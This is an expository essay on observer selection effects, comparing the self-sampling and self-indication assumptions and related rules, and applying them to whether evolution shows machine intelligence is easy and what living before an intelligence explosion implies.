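# Self-sampling, self-indication and updateless reasoning about an intelligence explosion

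## What observer selection is and why it bears on an intelligence explosion

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only observers can collect evidence, and observers exist only where certain conditions hold. Every observer will therefore find those conditions satisfied, however rare they are in the universe. The study of such effects is called anthropic reasoning. It bears on the prospects of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, each gain speeding the next, until they far exceed human ability. Some people have tried to judge these prospects from two facts: intelligence evolved on Earth, and everyone now alive lives before any explosion. But nobody could have found that intelligence had failed to evolve on their own planet, and nobody living before an explosion could have found themselves after it. How much we can learn from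 the two facts depends on how we allow for this. The two standard rules, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), often give conflicting answers. A third approach, updateless decision theory, is a way to choose a policy without first settling the probability.

### Selection effects and Bayes' rule

A selection effect exists whenever a thing's properties affect its chance of being sampled. LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, gives the telephone poll as the classic example. A pollster who phones people reaches only those who own telephones. If only wealthy people own them, the poll will give too much weight to the views of the wealthy. Making more calls won't help, since each one has the same bias.

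Bayes' rule shows how much harm this does. In its odds form, the rule compares two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, in the light of some evidence E:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = (P(H₁) / P(H₂)) × (P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂))

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence. The right side is the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true divided by its probability if H₂ is true. Suppose that either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of a town's households are wealthy, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. A pollster picks one household at random from the whole town and finds that it is wealthy. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, so the odds move from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of the wealthy town. Now suppose that only wealthy households have telephones, and the pollster picks from the telephone book instead. The household is certain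 to be wealthy on either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:1.

In an observation selection effect, the property being studied affects whether an observer exists. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes two scenarios for the evolution of intelligence. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. In "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both scenarios, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors, because the planets where evolution failed have no observers and never enter the sample.

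If you think of yourself as a random pick from the evolved civilisations, the observation "intelligence evolved on my planet" has probability 1 in either scenario, so it doesn't favour one over the other. This holds only if the universe is big enough for at least one civilisation to evolve even if intelligence is hard. In a small universe, there would almost certainly be no civilisations under Hard Intelligence, so the existence of even one would be strong evidence against it.

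Observer selection doesn't bias all the evidence from a planet's history. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use to navigate in the dark. Suppose it is equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of the planets with observers like us. Human intelligence didn't depend on echolocation, so we weren't guaranteed to find it on Earth. Finding it here therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 in favour of common echolocation, just as it would in an unbiased poll.

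### Two rules for counting observers

When hypotheses differ in how many observers they contain, ordinary Bayesian reasoning needs an additional rule for how to think of yourself as one observer among many. The rule is needed to assign a probability to the evidence that *you* observe something. The fact that someone, somewhere, observes it is not enough, because in a large enough universe with enough local variation, someone will make any given observation, so that fact could never count against any theory of such a universe.

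Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class. That class could be intelligent beings, humans, or creatures with exactly your memories and observations. SSA does not change the odds between two populated worlds until you learn something about your place in them.

SIA treats the fact that you exist as evidence. Other things being equal, it favours hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do. People who use SIA generally combine it with SSA, and "SIA" is now common shorthand for the combination.

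Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a thought experiment they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each in their own room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. The rooms are numbered from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 1,000, and nobody can see into another room or communicate with its occupant. You know all this, and you are in one of the rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

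Before you learn your room number, SSA assigns heads a probability of 1/2. Everyone in the reference class is in a room and knows what you know, however the coin fell, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose you then learn that your room is one of the first ten. Everyone would learn this on heads, but only ten people in a thousand, or 1 per cent, would on tails. The likelihood ratio is now 100 to 1 for heads, which raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 100/101, about 99 per cent.

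Under SIA, your existence favours tails by 100 to 1 before you see your room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads. Learning that you are in one of rooms 1 to 10 then favours heads by 100 to 1, as it did under SSA. The two factors cancel, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

Shulman and Bostrom also give SIA as a procedure. First assign probabilities to the possible worlds in the normal way. Multiply each by the number of observers whose situation you can't distinguish from your own, and rescale so that the total is 1. Then divide each world's probability evenly among those observers. The last step gives a probability for being a particular person in a particular world, and one can do the same under SSA:

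| Probability of | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| heads, before you know your room | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| heads, with you in room 7 | 1/20 | 1/1,010 |
| tails, with you in room 7 | 1/2,000 | 1/1,010 |
| heads, once you know you are in rooms 1 to 10 | 100/101 | 1/2 |

SSA assigns half of the probability to each side of the coin and divides that half equally among the people in the corresponding world, so each person in the more populous world gets a smaller share. SIA assigns the same probability to all 1,010 possible positions, so the world with more people gets more of the total.

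One argument for SIA supposes that God repeats the experiment a thousand times. About 500 tosses land heads and create 5,000 people in total, while the other 500 create 500,000. Roughly 1 in 101 of all these people live in a heads world, as do half of those in rooms 1 to 10, and both figures match SIA. A defender of SSA can reply that God tossed the coin only once, and that you are not a sample from people who might have existed but never did. SIA is also hard to accept because it implies that you should bet at 100 to 1 that a fair coin landed tails, solely because you exist.

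Another difficulty with SSA is that its answer depends on the reference class. It gives 100/101 only if the class can include people who discover they are in high-numbered rooms as well as people who discover they are in low-numbered ones. If the class includes only observers who have found themselves in one of the first ten rooms, everyone in it shares your evidence under both heads and tails, and SSA stays at 1/2.

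SIA avoids this, provided that the reference class includes everyone whose situation you can't distinguish from yours. If a world contains N members of the class, and n of them are in such a situation, SIA multiplies the world's probability by N, for the number of observers. SSA then multiplies it by n/N, the chance that a random member has your evidence. The two factors multiply to n, so enlarging the class makes no difference.

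### The intelligence explosion and the evidence for one

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965 (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

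Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if the process runs short of computing power, data or human labour. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Their paper concentrates on a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Suppose AI algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, and the more capable AI that results helps to find further improvements. If those improvements now arrive more than 1 per cent faster, the growth rate itself rises. If they arrive exactly 1 per cent faster, growth stays exponential, and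 below that it gradually fades. Good's looser sense is more useful for reasoning about observers, which depends on whether machines come to far exceed human ability and how many minds exist afterwards, because neither requires anything to become infinite.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but no demonstration that the process can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of AI benchmark scores, to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent, which they got by taking the fourfold productivity gain that staff at the AI company Anthropic reported for themselves and spreading it over the 16 points between two of its models. They consider fourfold very likely an overestimate,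 though they also think the productivity gain per point is rising. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a newer outside measurement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which still works mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the pace has doubled, the process could still fizzle out later. Anthropic's own statements are mixed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares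 two of them from November. In an amended share prospectus, the company declared that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress, based on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future.

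None of this amounts to an explosion in Good's sense, so if one comes, people alive today are observers who lived before it. Measurements inside AI companies provide little evidence about much later stages of AI development. This is partly why reasoning from our own position is appealing, since it doesn't require access to anyone's data.

People have applied that reasoning to two questions. The first is whether our having evolved shows that machine intelligence is easy to reach. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that human engineers can probably produce intelligence before long, since blind evolution did. An explosion requires machines that can take over their designers' work, so it matters whether evolution produced intelligence easily or by luck that the selection effect hides from us.

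The other question is whether our living before an explosion shows that none will come, or that only a certain kind will. An explosion might fill the future with huge numbers of machine minds, or it might leave hardly any observers. God's Coin Toss has a similar structure if the room numbers stand for order of birth, since someone in room 7 has to decide whether there are three more rooms or 993. In the doomsday argument, SSA is applied to our own early number, and the conclusion is that the total is probably small. SIA favours larger totals by enough to cancel this effect. The dispute is then over whether our early place in history counts against every explosion, only against those that would leave a great many observers after us, or against none.

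## Choosing whom to count and by which rule

The arguments for SSA and SIA come mostly from cosmology and from thought experiments about coins and memory loss.

### Testing theories in a very large universe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends SSA partly by looking at how cosmologists test their theories. In a large enough universe, someone makes every possible observation, because instruments fail and, very rarely, a random fluctuation in a cloud of gas even assembles a brain with false memories of an experiment. *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), explains why this is a problem for measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists find that its temperature is about 2.7 kelvin. But if the universe is vast, somebody gets a reading of 2.7 whether the true temperature is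 2.7 or 3.1. The evidence "someone measures 2.7" then has a probability of almost 1 on both theories, so it can't favour either.

Under SSA, the evidence is that *you* get this reading, and its probability is the fraction of observers in your reference class who get it. Suppose nearly everyone who takes the measurement reads 2.7 if the first theory is true, but only one in a billion does if the second is true. The likelihood ratio is then about a billion to one, which fits how confident cosmologists are.

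Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a proposal that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann published in 1895. Boltzmann wanted to explain why our surroundings are so orderly, when disordered arrangements of matter are far more probable. He suggested that the universe as a whole is disordered, that small regions become orderly by chance, and that we live in one of them because life can't exist anywhere else. The standard objection is that the orderly region we see is much larger than life requires. If Boltzmann were right, some observers would see a region this large, but almost all would live in small ones, because small regions would be far more common. Under SSA, the theory therefore gives a tiny probability to what we see.

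These cases show that evidence has to include the fact that we are the ones who have it. They don't show that SSA is the only way to include it, and Bostrom claims only that science needs SSA or something like it. SIA also works for the background radiation. If the two theories predict equally many observers, far more of them measure 2.7 kelvin under the first theory than under the second, so SIA favours the first.

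Bostrom's thought experiments have a similar limitation. In one from *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another chapter of the book, a dungeon holds 100 prisoners in separate cells. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and the other ten are red. A prisoner who knows this, and nothing else of relevance, should be 90 per cent confident of being in a blue cell, whether or not anyone assigned the cells at random. If all the prisoners had some other level of confidence, an outsider could offer them bets that each would accept but that would be certain to lose them money as a group.

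The philosopher John Leslie's examples extend this to people who live at different times. In one, three people receive an emerald in one century and 5,000 receive one in a later century. If you have an emerald and don't know which century it is, you should bet on the later one. In a variant, the two groups are of opposite sexes, and a woman who knows she is in one of the groups should bet that the larger group is female. If these answers are right, a reference class can include people of both sexes and of different centuries. But in these examples the total number of observers is the same on every hypothesis, so SIA and SSA give the same answers. The two rules give different answers only when the total is uncertain, which is also when the choice of reference class begins to matter.

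### Reference classes and observer-moments

A reference class can consist of civilisations, people or moments of experience. In a world with one civilisation of ten billion people and another of one billion, a random person belongs to the larger civilisation with probability 10/11, but a random civilisation is the larger one with probability 1/2. Bostrom points out that the two ways of sampling agree only if all civilisations have the same number of members.

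In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom suggests a finer unit, the observer-moment, which is a brief stretch of one observer's experience. Under the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. This allows for uncertainty about *when* you are as well as who you are. For example, if the only observer who ever exists is a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, he should at any moment be 2/3 confident that he is in Room 1. The length of a moment doesn't matter as long as it is constant and short enough for the question. Bostrom thinks it may be best to measure length by amount of experience rather than clock time, in which case a mind running on a faster computer would have more moments per hour.

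Observer-moments also make new reference classes possible. In Bostrom's Incubator thought experiment, a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man with a black beard. On heads it creates two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. You see that your beard is black. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

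If we count one observer-moment per man per hour and put them all in the same class, there are four moments on heads and two on tails. In either case, a man knows that his beard is black in only one of them. The likelihood of knowing that your beard is black is therefore 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If the class contains only moments in which a man knows that his beard is black, that likelihood is 1 however the coin landed, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

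Bostrom argues that the narrower class is permissible. The usual objection is that you should start from what you believed in the dark and update on the colour of your beard. He replies that when the lights come on you also stop being someone who is in the dark, so your new evidence isn't just your old evidence plus a colour. He claims only that this makes the narrower class a coherent choice, not that anyone must use it. He wants the freedom to choose because a single class of all observer-moments leads to conclusions he finds implausible, including that of the doomsday argument.

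The reference class can't be too narrow. Suppose it contains only the moments that you can't distinguish from your own. Every moment in it then has your evidence, so the evidence has probability 1 on any theory under which at least one such moment exists. In a vast universe, such a moment would exist even if the background radiation were at 3.1 kelvin, so your evidence would not count against that theory, which is the problem SSA was supposed to solve. Bostrom therefore requires the class to include some observers whose evidence differs from yours, but he does not say exactly which ones.

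He compares the remaining freedom to the choice of a prior probability, which also varies among reasonable people. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects the comparison. Unlike a prior, a decision to count or exclude apes, for example, expresses no belief about the world, so he thinks it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about the future. Neal's objection matters little for the background radiation, where almost any broad class gives the same answer. It is more serious for an intelligence explosion, since the hypotheses differ on how many observers there will be and of what kind.

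### Sleeping Beauty and the radio lottery

The best-known argument for SIA uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep. If a fair coin lands heads, they let her sleep until Wednesday, when the experiment ends. If it lands tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. Beauty knows the whole plan, but nothing in the room shows what day it is. When she wakes before Wednesday, what probability should she give to heads?

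The philosopher David Lewis defended the answer 1/2. The coin is fair, and Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing new by waking. Elga's answer is 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads, because each tails produces two. SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class contains only Beauty's awakenings, and SIA gives 1/3.

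Elga's argument for 1/3 starts from what Beauty should think if the researchers tell her that it is Monday. They don't need the result until Tuesday, so they could toss the coin on Monday evening. It seems that Beauty, knowing it is Monday, should give heads a probability of 1/2, like anyone else waiting for a fair coin toss. But if she gave heads 1/2 before learning the day, Bayes' rule would take her to 2/3, because after heads she wakes only on Monday, while after tails her awakening is equally likely to be on Monday or Tuesday. If she starts from 1/3, the same update takes her to 1/2. Bostrom has replied that she can give 1/2 both before and after learning the day, because learning it changes her reference class. This is the same move as using the narrower reference class in Incubator.

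People also argue for 1/3 using bets. Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can take a bet that wins her $2 on tails and costs her $3 on heads. She should decline if she thinks heads and tails are equally likely. But if she always accepts, she loses $3 in a heads run and wins $4 in a tails run, so she comes out ahead on average. I find this argument weaker than it looks, because she places twice as many bets when the coin lands tails. If only one bet counted per run, she would lose $3 on heads and win $2 on tails, so accepting would be a mistake.

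Neal has a stronger argument, in which a Prince sleeps in the same room as Beauty. The researchers wake him on both days, however the coin lands, and again erase his memory of Monday. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because the chance of finding her awake is 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails. Beauty has the same information as the Prince and can see that his reasoning is correct, so it would be odd for her to keep her probability of heads at 1/2.

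In another of Neal's examples, a sailor visits two ports, and a woman in each wants a child with him. He tosses a coin. On tails he has a child with each woman, and on heads he has one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and neither you nor your mother has seen the guidebook or knows whether you have a half-sibling. From your mother's point of view, the chance that she would have a child was 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so she now gives heads a probability of 1/3. If you should agree with her, you should treat your own existence as evidence, as SIA requires.

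A defender of SSA can get the same answers by enlarging the reference class. If it includes very many people who exist however the coin lands, SSA gives both Beauty and the sailor's child a credence of nearly 1/3. This doesn't work in an otherwise empty world, where the coin decides the total number of observers. SSA then stays at 1/2, and there is no Prince or mother to disagree with. So the companion cases support SIA most clearly when someone would have existed either way, and extending it to whole universes requires further argument.

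Carl Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, illustrate that step with a lottery. A radio show tosses a coin. On heads it calls one random number from the telephone directory, and on tails it calls 100. If you get a call, the probability of tails is 100/101, because you were 100 times more likely to be called on tails. Under SIA, coming into existence is like getting the call. The analogy is imperfect because people who aren't called still exist and can notice that they weren't called, which people who never come into existence can't do.

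The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, considers SIA ad hoc. He traces it to a suggestion that Dennis Dieks made in 1992 and that others developed to cancel the doomsday argument. Sleeping Beauty and the sailor's child weaken this charge, since they support SIA without referring to doomsday. Ćirković also points out that someone who rejects SIA need not prefer worlds with few observers. They only deny that having more observers counts in a theory's favour by itself.

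### Why the reference class drops out under SIA

Recall that SIA multiplies a world's prior probability P by N, the number of observers in the class, and that SSA multiplies it by n/N, the share of them who are in your situation. The size of the class cancels:

P × N × (n/N) = P × n

The reference class must include everyone who could have your evidence. If it left out Beauty's Tuesday awakening, for instance, n would be 1 on tails instead of 2.

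In Sleeping Beauty, n is 1 on heads and 2 on tails. Neal's calculations for three different classes show how much N matters under SSA alone (the million awakenings in the last row are an illustrative figure):

| Awakenings in the class | N on heads | N on tails | Heads under SSA | Heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty's | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Beauty's and the Prince's | 3 | 4 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
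| These and a million by other people | 1,000,003 | 1,000,004 | about 1/3 | 1/3 |

Neal concludes from the proof that if the reference class always cancels out, a rule that begins by choosing one is probably not the clearest way to describe the reasoning. He also concludes that it should be possible to do without a reference class.

### Conditioning on all your memories

Neal's own rule is full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). You condition on the fact that *someone* exists with all of your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher. The rule is "non-indexical" because it leaves out the fact that this person is you.

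Neal illustrates the rule with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. Every subject sits alone and tosses a coin three times. You are a subject, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects rises from 5 per cent to 6.9 per cent. Neal considers this wrong because you were bound to get some sequence, so the particular one shouldn't matter, and the fact that you are in the experiment at all should favour a larger number of subjects by more than this. If you also condition on the rest of your memories, the chance that any given subject has your exact life history and gets this sequence is minute, so a match is about 20 times as likely with 20 subjects as with one. The probability of 20 subjects becomes 20/210, or 9.5 per cent, which is also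 the answer under SIA.

In general, let ε be the chance that any one observer has exactly your memories. If there are N observers, the chance that at least one of them has your memories is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

When Nε is much smaller than 1, this is very close to Nε. Ten times as many observers then make your evidence ten times as likely, just as under SIA. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the effect fades as the universe grows. Compare a world with another that has ten times as many observers:

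| Expected number of people with your memories, in the smaller and larger world | Chance that at least one exists | Likelihood ratio for the larger world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.001 and 0.00995 | about 10 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.632 and 0.99995 | about 1.6 |
| 10 and 100 | 0.99995 and almost exactly 1 | about 1 |

SIA gives a ratio of 10 in every row. FNC favours hypotheses with more observers only until someone with your memories is almost certain to exist. The same difference appears in Sleeping Beauty. Neal gets 1/3 for heads because small details, such as the path of a fly on the wall, will differ between Monday and Tuesday, so tails gives Beauty's exact experience two chances to occur. If the two awakenings were identical, the second would add no chance, and FNC would give 1/2.

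In cosmology, you can't use FNC to tell theories apart if they all imply a universe large enough to contain someone with your memories, including the memory of reading 2.7 kelvin. Neal avoids this problem by considering only universes too small to be likely to contain such duplicates, and he distrusts thought experiments that go to greater extremes. Brian Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, finds this unconvincing, partly because FNC favours larger universes up to the point where it stops working. He suggests adding a principle of indifference, under which you are equally likely to be any of the agents you can't distinguish from yourself. If a multiverse contains regions with different physical constants, you can use this principle to infer which kind of region you are probably in, but not which theory of the whole multiverse is true.

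### An amended rule from 2026

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, object to what FNC implies about life on other planets. They imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a jail cell and knows nothing about astronomy. The universe has S sites where life could begin. Life arises at each site with probability θ, conscious observers then follow with probability φ, and those observers include someone with Alice's memories with probability ε. The chance that someone with her memories exists anywhere is about S × θ × φ × ε, as long as that product is small. Alice doesn't know even roughly how large θ is, so her prior gives equal weight to each factor of ten, which makes its density proportional to 1/θ. Under FNC, she updates on the fact that someone with her memories exists. This multiplies the prior by θ and makes every value of θ equally likely. Alice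 is then 99.9 per cent sure, from her own existence alone, that life arises at more than one site in a thousand.

Their alternative is full indexical conditioning (FIC), a possibility that Neal had mentioned and rejected. Under FIC, Alice conditions on two things: that someone with her memories exists, and that this person is the one selected from all the observers in the reference class. If there are M observers, the first has probability εM and the second has probability 1/M. The product is ε for any M of at least 1, and zero if there are no observers. The number of observers has cancelled out. Averaging over the possible values of M gives

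ε × (1 − (1 − θφ)ˢ)

which is ε times the chance that at least one site produces observers. With a million sites, Alice's existence counts against values of θφ well below one in a million and hardly distinguishes between larger ones. This is the usual SSA result, that our existence shows only that observers are not so rare that there would probably be none.

The strength of the objection to FNC depends on what you already think of SIA. Someone who accepts SIA can say that Alice is right, because a universe with more life has more chances to produce her. The 99.9 per cent figure also depends on the chosen prior and on the universe being small enough for the approximation to hold.

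FIC brings back the reference class, though Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice is harmless if the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice comes from Wales and wants to compare its population with that of the United States. If the class is everyone in those two countries, the probability of her evidence is proportional to the Welsh share of their combined population. If she began with every share equally likely, the probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If the class is instead everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, the formula becomes the Welsh share of the United Kingdom multiplied by the United Kingdom's share of the total, so the same evidence bears on several proportions at once. If the class contains only Alice, selecting her has probability 1 and FIC becomes FNC.

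The argument is informal, and the paper leaves a full theory of reference classes to later work. The argument is also less reassuring when the question is not about a proportion. In Sleeping Beauty, FIC multiplies the prior by ε × n/N, so it gives the same answers as SSA, which are 1/2, 2/5 or about 1/3, depending on the class. These answers converge as the class grows only because the extra awakenings happen however the coin lands. For an intelligence explosion, however, most of the observers who might be added to the class exist on only some hypotheses.

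The table lists what each rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by, and what you have to supply in order to use it.

| Rule | What it counts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | the share of observers in the class who are in your situation, n/N | a reference class, and the number of its members on each hypothesis |
| SSSA | the share of observer-moments in the class that match yours | a class of observer-moments, and a way to measure their length |
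| SIA (with SSA) | the number of observers in your situation, n | that number on each hypothesis, but no particular class |
| FNC | the chance that at least one observer has all your memories | the number of observers and the chance that each has your memories, but no class |
| FIC | the chance that someone with your memories exists and is the one selected | everything FNC needs, and a reference class |

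## Judging from evolution how hard machine intelligence is

SSA and SIA lead to sharply different conclusions about an old argument that engineers should be able to build machine intelligence because evolution has already produced intelligence. Moravec (1976) compared intelligence to flight in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it, and a few decades after the first aeroplanes, people had far surpassed these animals. He inferred from such cases that if evolution has built something, designing something equally good can't be impossibly difficult. Moravec thought that machine intelligence mainly lacked fast hardware. He estimated that the computers of his day were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years.

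Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, bases the argument on two premises. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, we can produce human-level AI before long. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be much faster. By "before long" he means within centuries, and he allows that a disaster or a deliberate ban could prevent it. Unlike Moravec, he thinks we mainly lack good algorithms. Human-level AI is the first step in his case for an intelligence explosion. He argues that it would soon lead to machines more intelligent than any human, and then to machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

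### The premise that selection effects attack

Shulman and Bostrom find two different arguments here. What they call the argument from problem difficulty has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
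4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

"Non-hard" means roughly that evolution gets there on most planets with life, without extraordinary luck.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but proposes a particular method, the genetic algorithm. This is a program that makes many variants of a design, keeps the ones that do best on some test, and then varies those. The remaining premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to do as much of this work as natural selection did in our past, within a human timescale. Engineers could then get human-level intelligence by repeating evolution, even if they didn't understand the result.

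Selection effects cast doubt on premise 2, which both versions need. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, where evolution succeeds on 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, premise 1 is still true because evolution did produce us, but it needed more luck than an engineer could count on. Chalmers comes close to this objection when he considers a stronger first premise, that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". He grants that anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck would deny this premise, but he still finds it plausible. The fact that intelligence evolved here can't make it plausible, though, since people on a planet where evolution did need extraordinary luck would observe the same thing.

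Premise 3 is also open to doubt, for a reason unrelated to observers. It relies on some optimism about engineers, which needs its own evidence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that too much optimism would make the argument unnecessary, because if engineers can solve problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution, it hardly matters how difficult intelligence was to evolve. Shulman's slides list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution therefore gives at most an upper limit on how difficult something is for us. If premise 2 is false, that limit is too high to be useful, but machine intelligence could still be easy to build.

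### Why SIA favours easy evolution

Suppose you are equally confident in Hard and Non-hard Intelligence before taking your own existence into account. You would expect about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like you if Non-hard Intelligence is true. SIA multiplies the odds by that number, so Non-hard Intelligence becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence.

Ordinary evidence, such as fossils and genomes, can't outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that everything else we know makes Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times as probable as the alternative. Even then, the odds are 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1 in favour of Non-hard Intelligence. They say that someone who accepts SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve, a bet that needs odds of only 10¹² to 1.

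That is a reason to be suspicious of SIA as well as a reason to accept the evolutionary argument. Shulman describes the result as almost an a priori argument, because the likelihood ratio overwhelms most priors almost regardless of the data. SIA has other consequences like this, such as requiring anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that we live in one. People who are willing to accept this will find premise 2 secure, but those who think biology should have more influence on the answer will look for another rule.

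SIA does not favour the very easiest evolution, however, because it counts observers in *our* situation, and we appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence typically evolved within a few hundred million years, more planets would have it, but few of them would have a civilisation that arrived as late as ours. A simple model shows the size of this effect. Suppose that intelligence has the same small chance of appearing each year on every suitable planet, and that the average wait is μ billion years. The number of planets on which it first appears at about 4.5 billion years is then proportional to

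(1/μ) × e^(−4.5/μ)

The number of planets like ours is largest when the average wait for intelligence, μ, is 4.5 billion years. If the average wait is half a billion years, there are about 330 times fewer, because intelligence nearly always arrived much earlier. If it is 45 billion years, there are only about four times fewer. So for someone who uses SIA, our late arrival counts heavily against very quick evolution and much less against evolution that is slow by a similar factor. Shulman and Bostrom think the combination of SIA and our late arrival may favour an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence usually takes several billion years and evolves fairly reliably, though not on every planet with life.

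### What other species show under SSA

Under SSA, by contrast, the bare fact that we evolved favours neither scenario if the universe is large enough. The same is true of everything our evolution required. Shulman and Bostrom mention the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems and even the layout of the Solar System. Any of these could have taken enormous luck, and we couldn't tell from the fact that it happened.

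Traits that our ancestors didn't need are more informative. Finding echolocation on Earth, for example, favoured the hypothesis that it is common over the hypothesis that it is rare by 100 to 1. That calculation covers only planets that already have observers, though, so it shows only that echolocation is easy to evolve once the conditions for observers are in place. If echolocation needs a nervous system, the calculation can't reveal whether nervous systems are extremely rare.

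We can ask a similar question about components of intelligence, such as complex learning. All observers will find complex learning among their own ancestors, but they may not find it in a distant branch of life that evolved it separately. Suppose observers find such a separate case on 1 per cent of their planets if complex learning is hard to evolve, and on all of them if it is easy. Finding one on Earth then favours "easy" by 100 to 1, as with echolocation.

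These are cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same trait independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and communicate visually. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl and returns to its den several times, then comes out, holds the bowl with three tentacles and pulls on the cork with a fourth.

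Crows and ravens are more closely related to us, and our last common ancestor with them lived about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number. Moravec tells of elephants that packed mud into the bells their owners had put on them, then went out at night to steal bananas.

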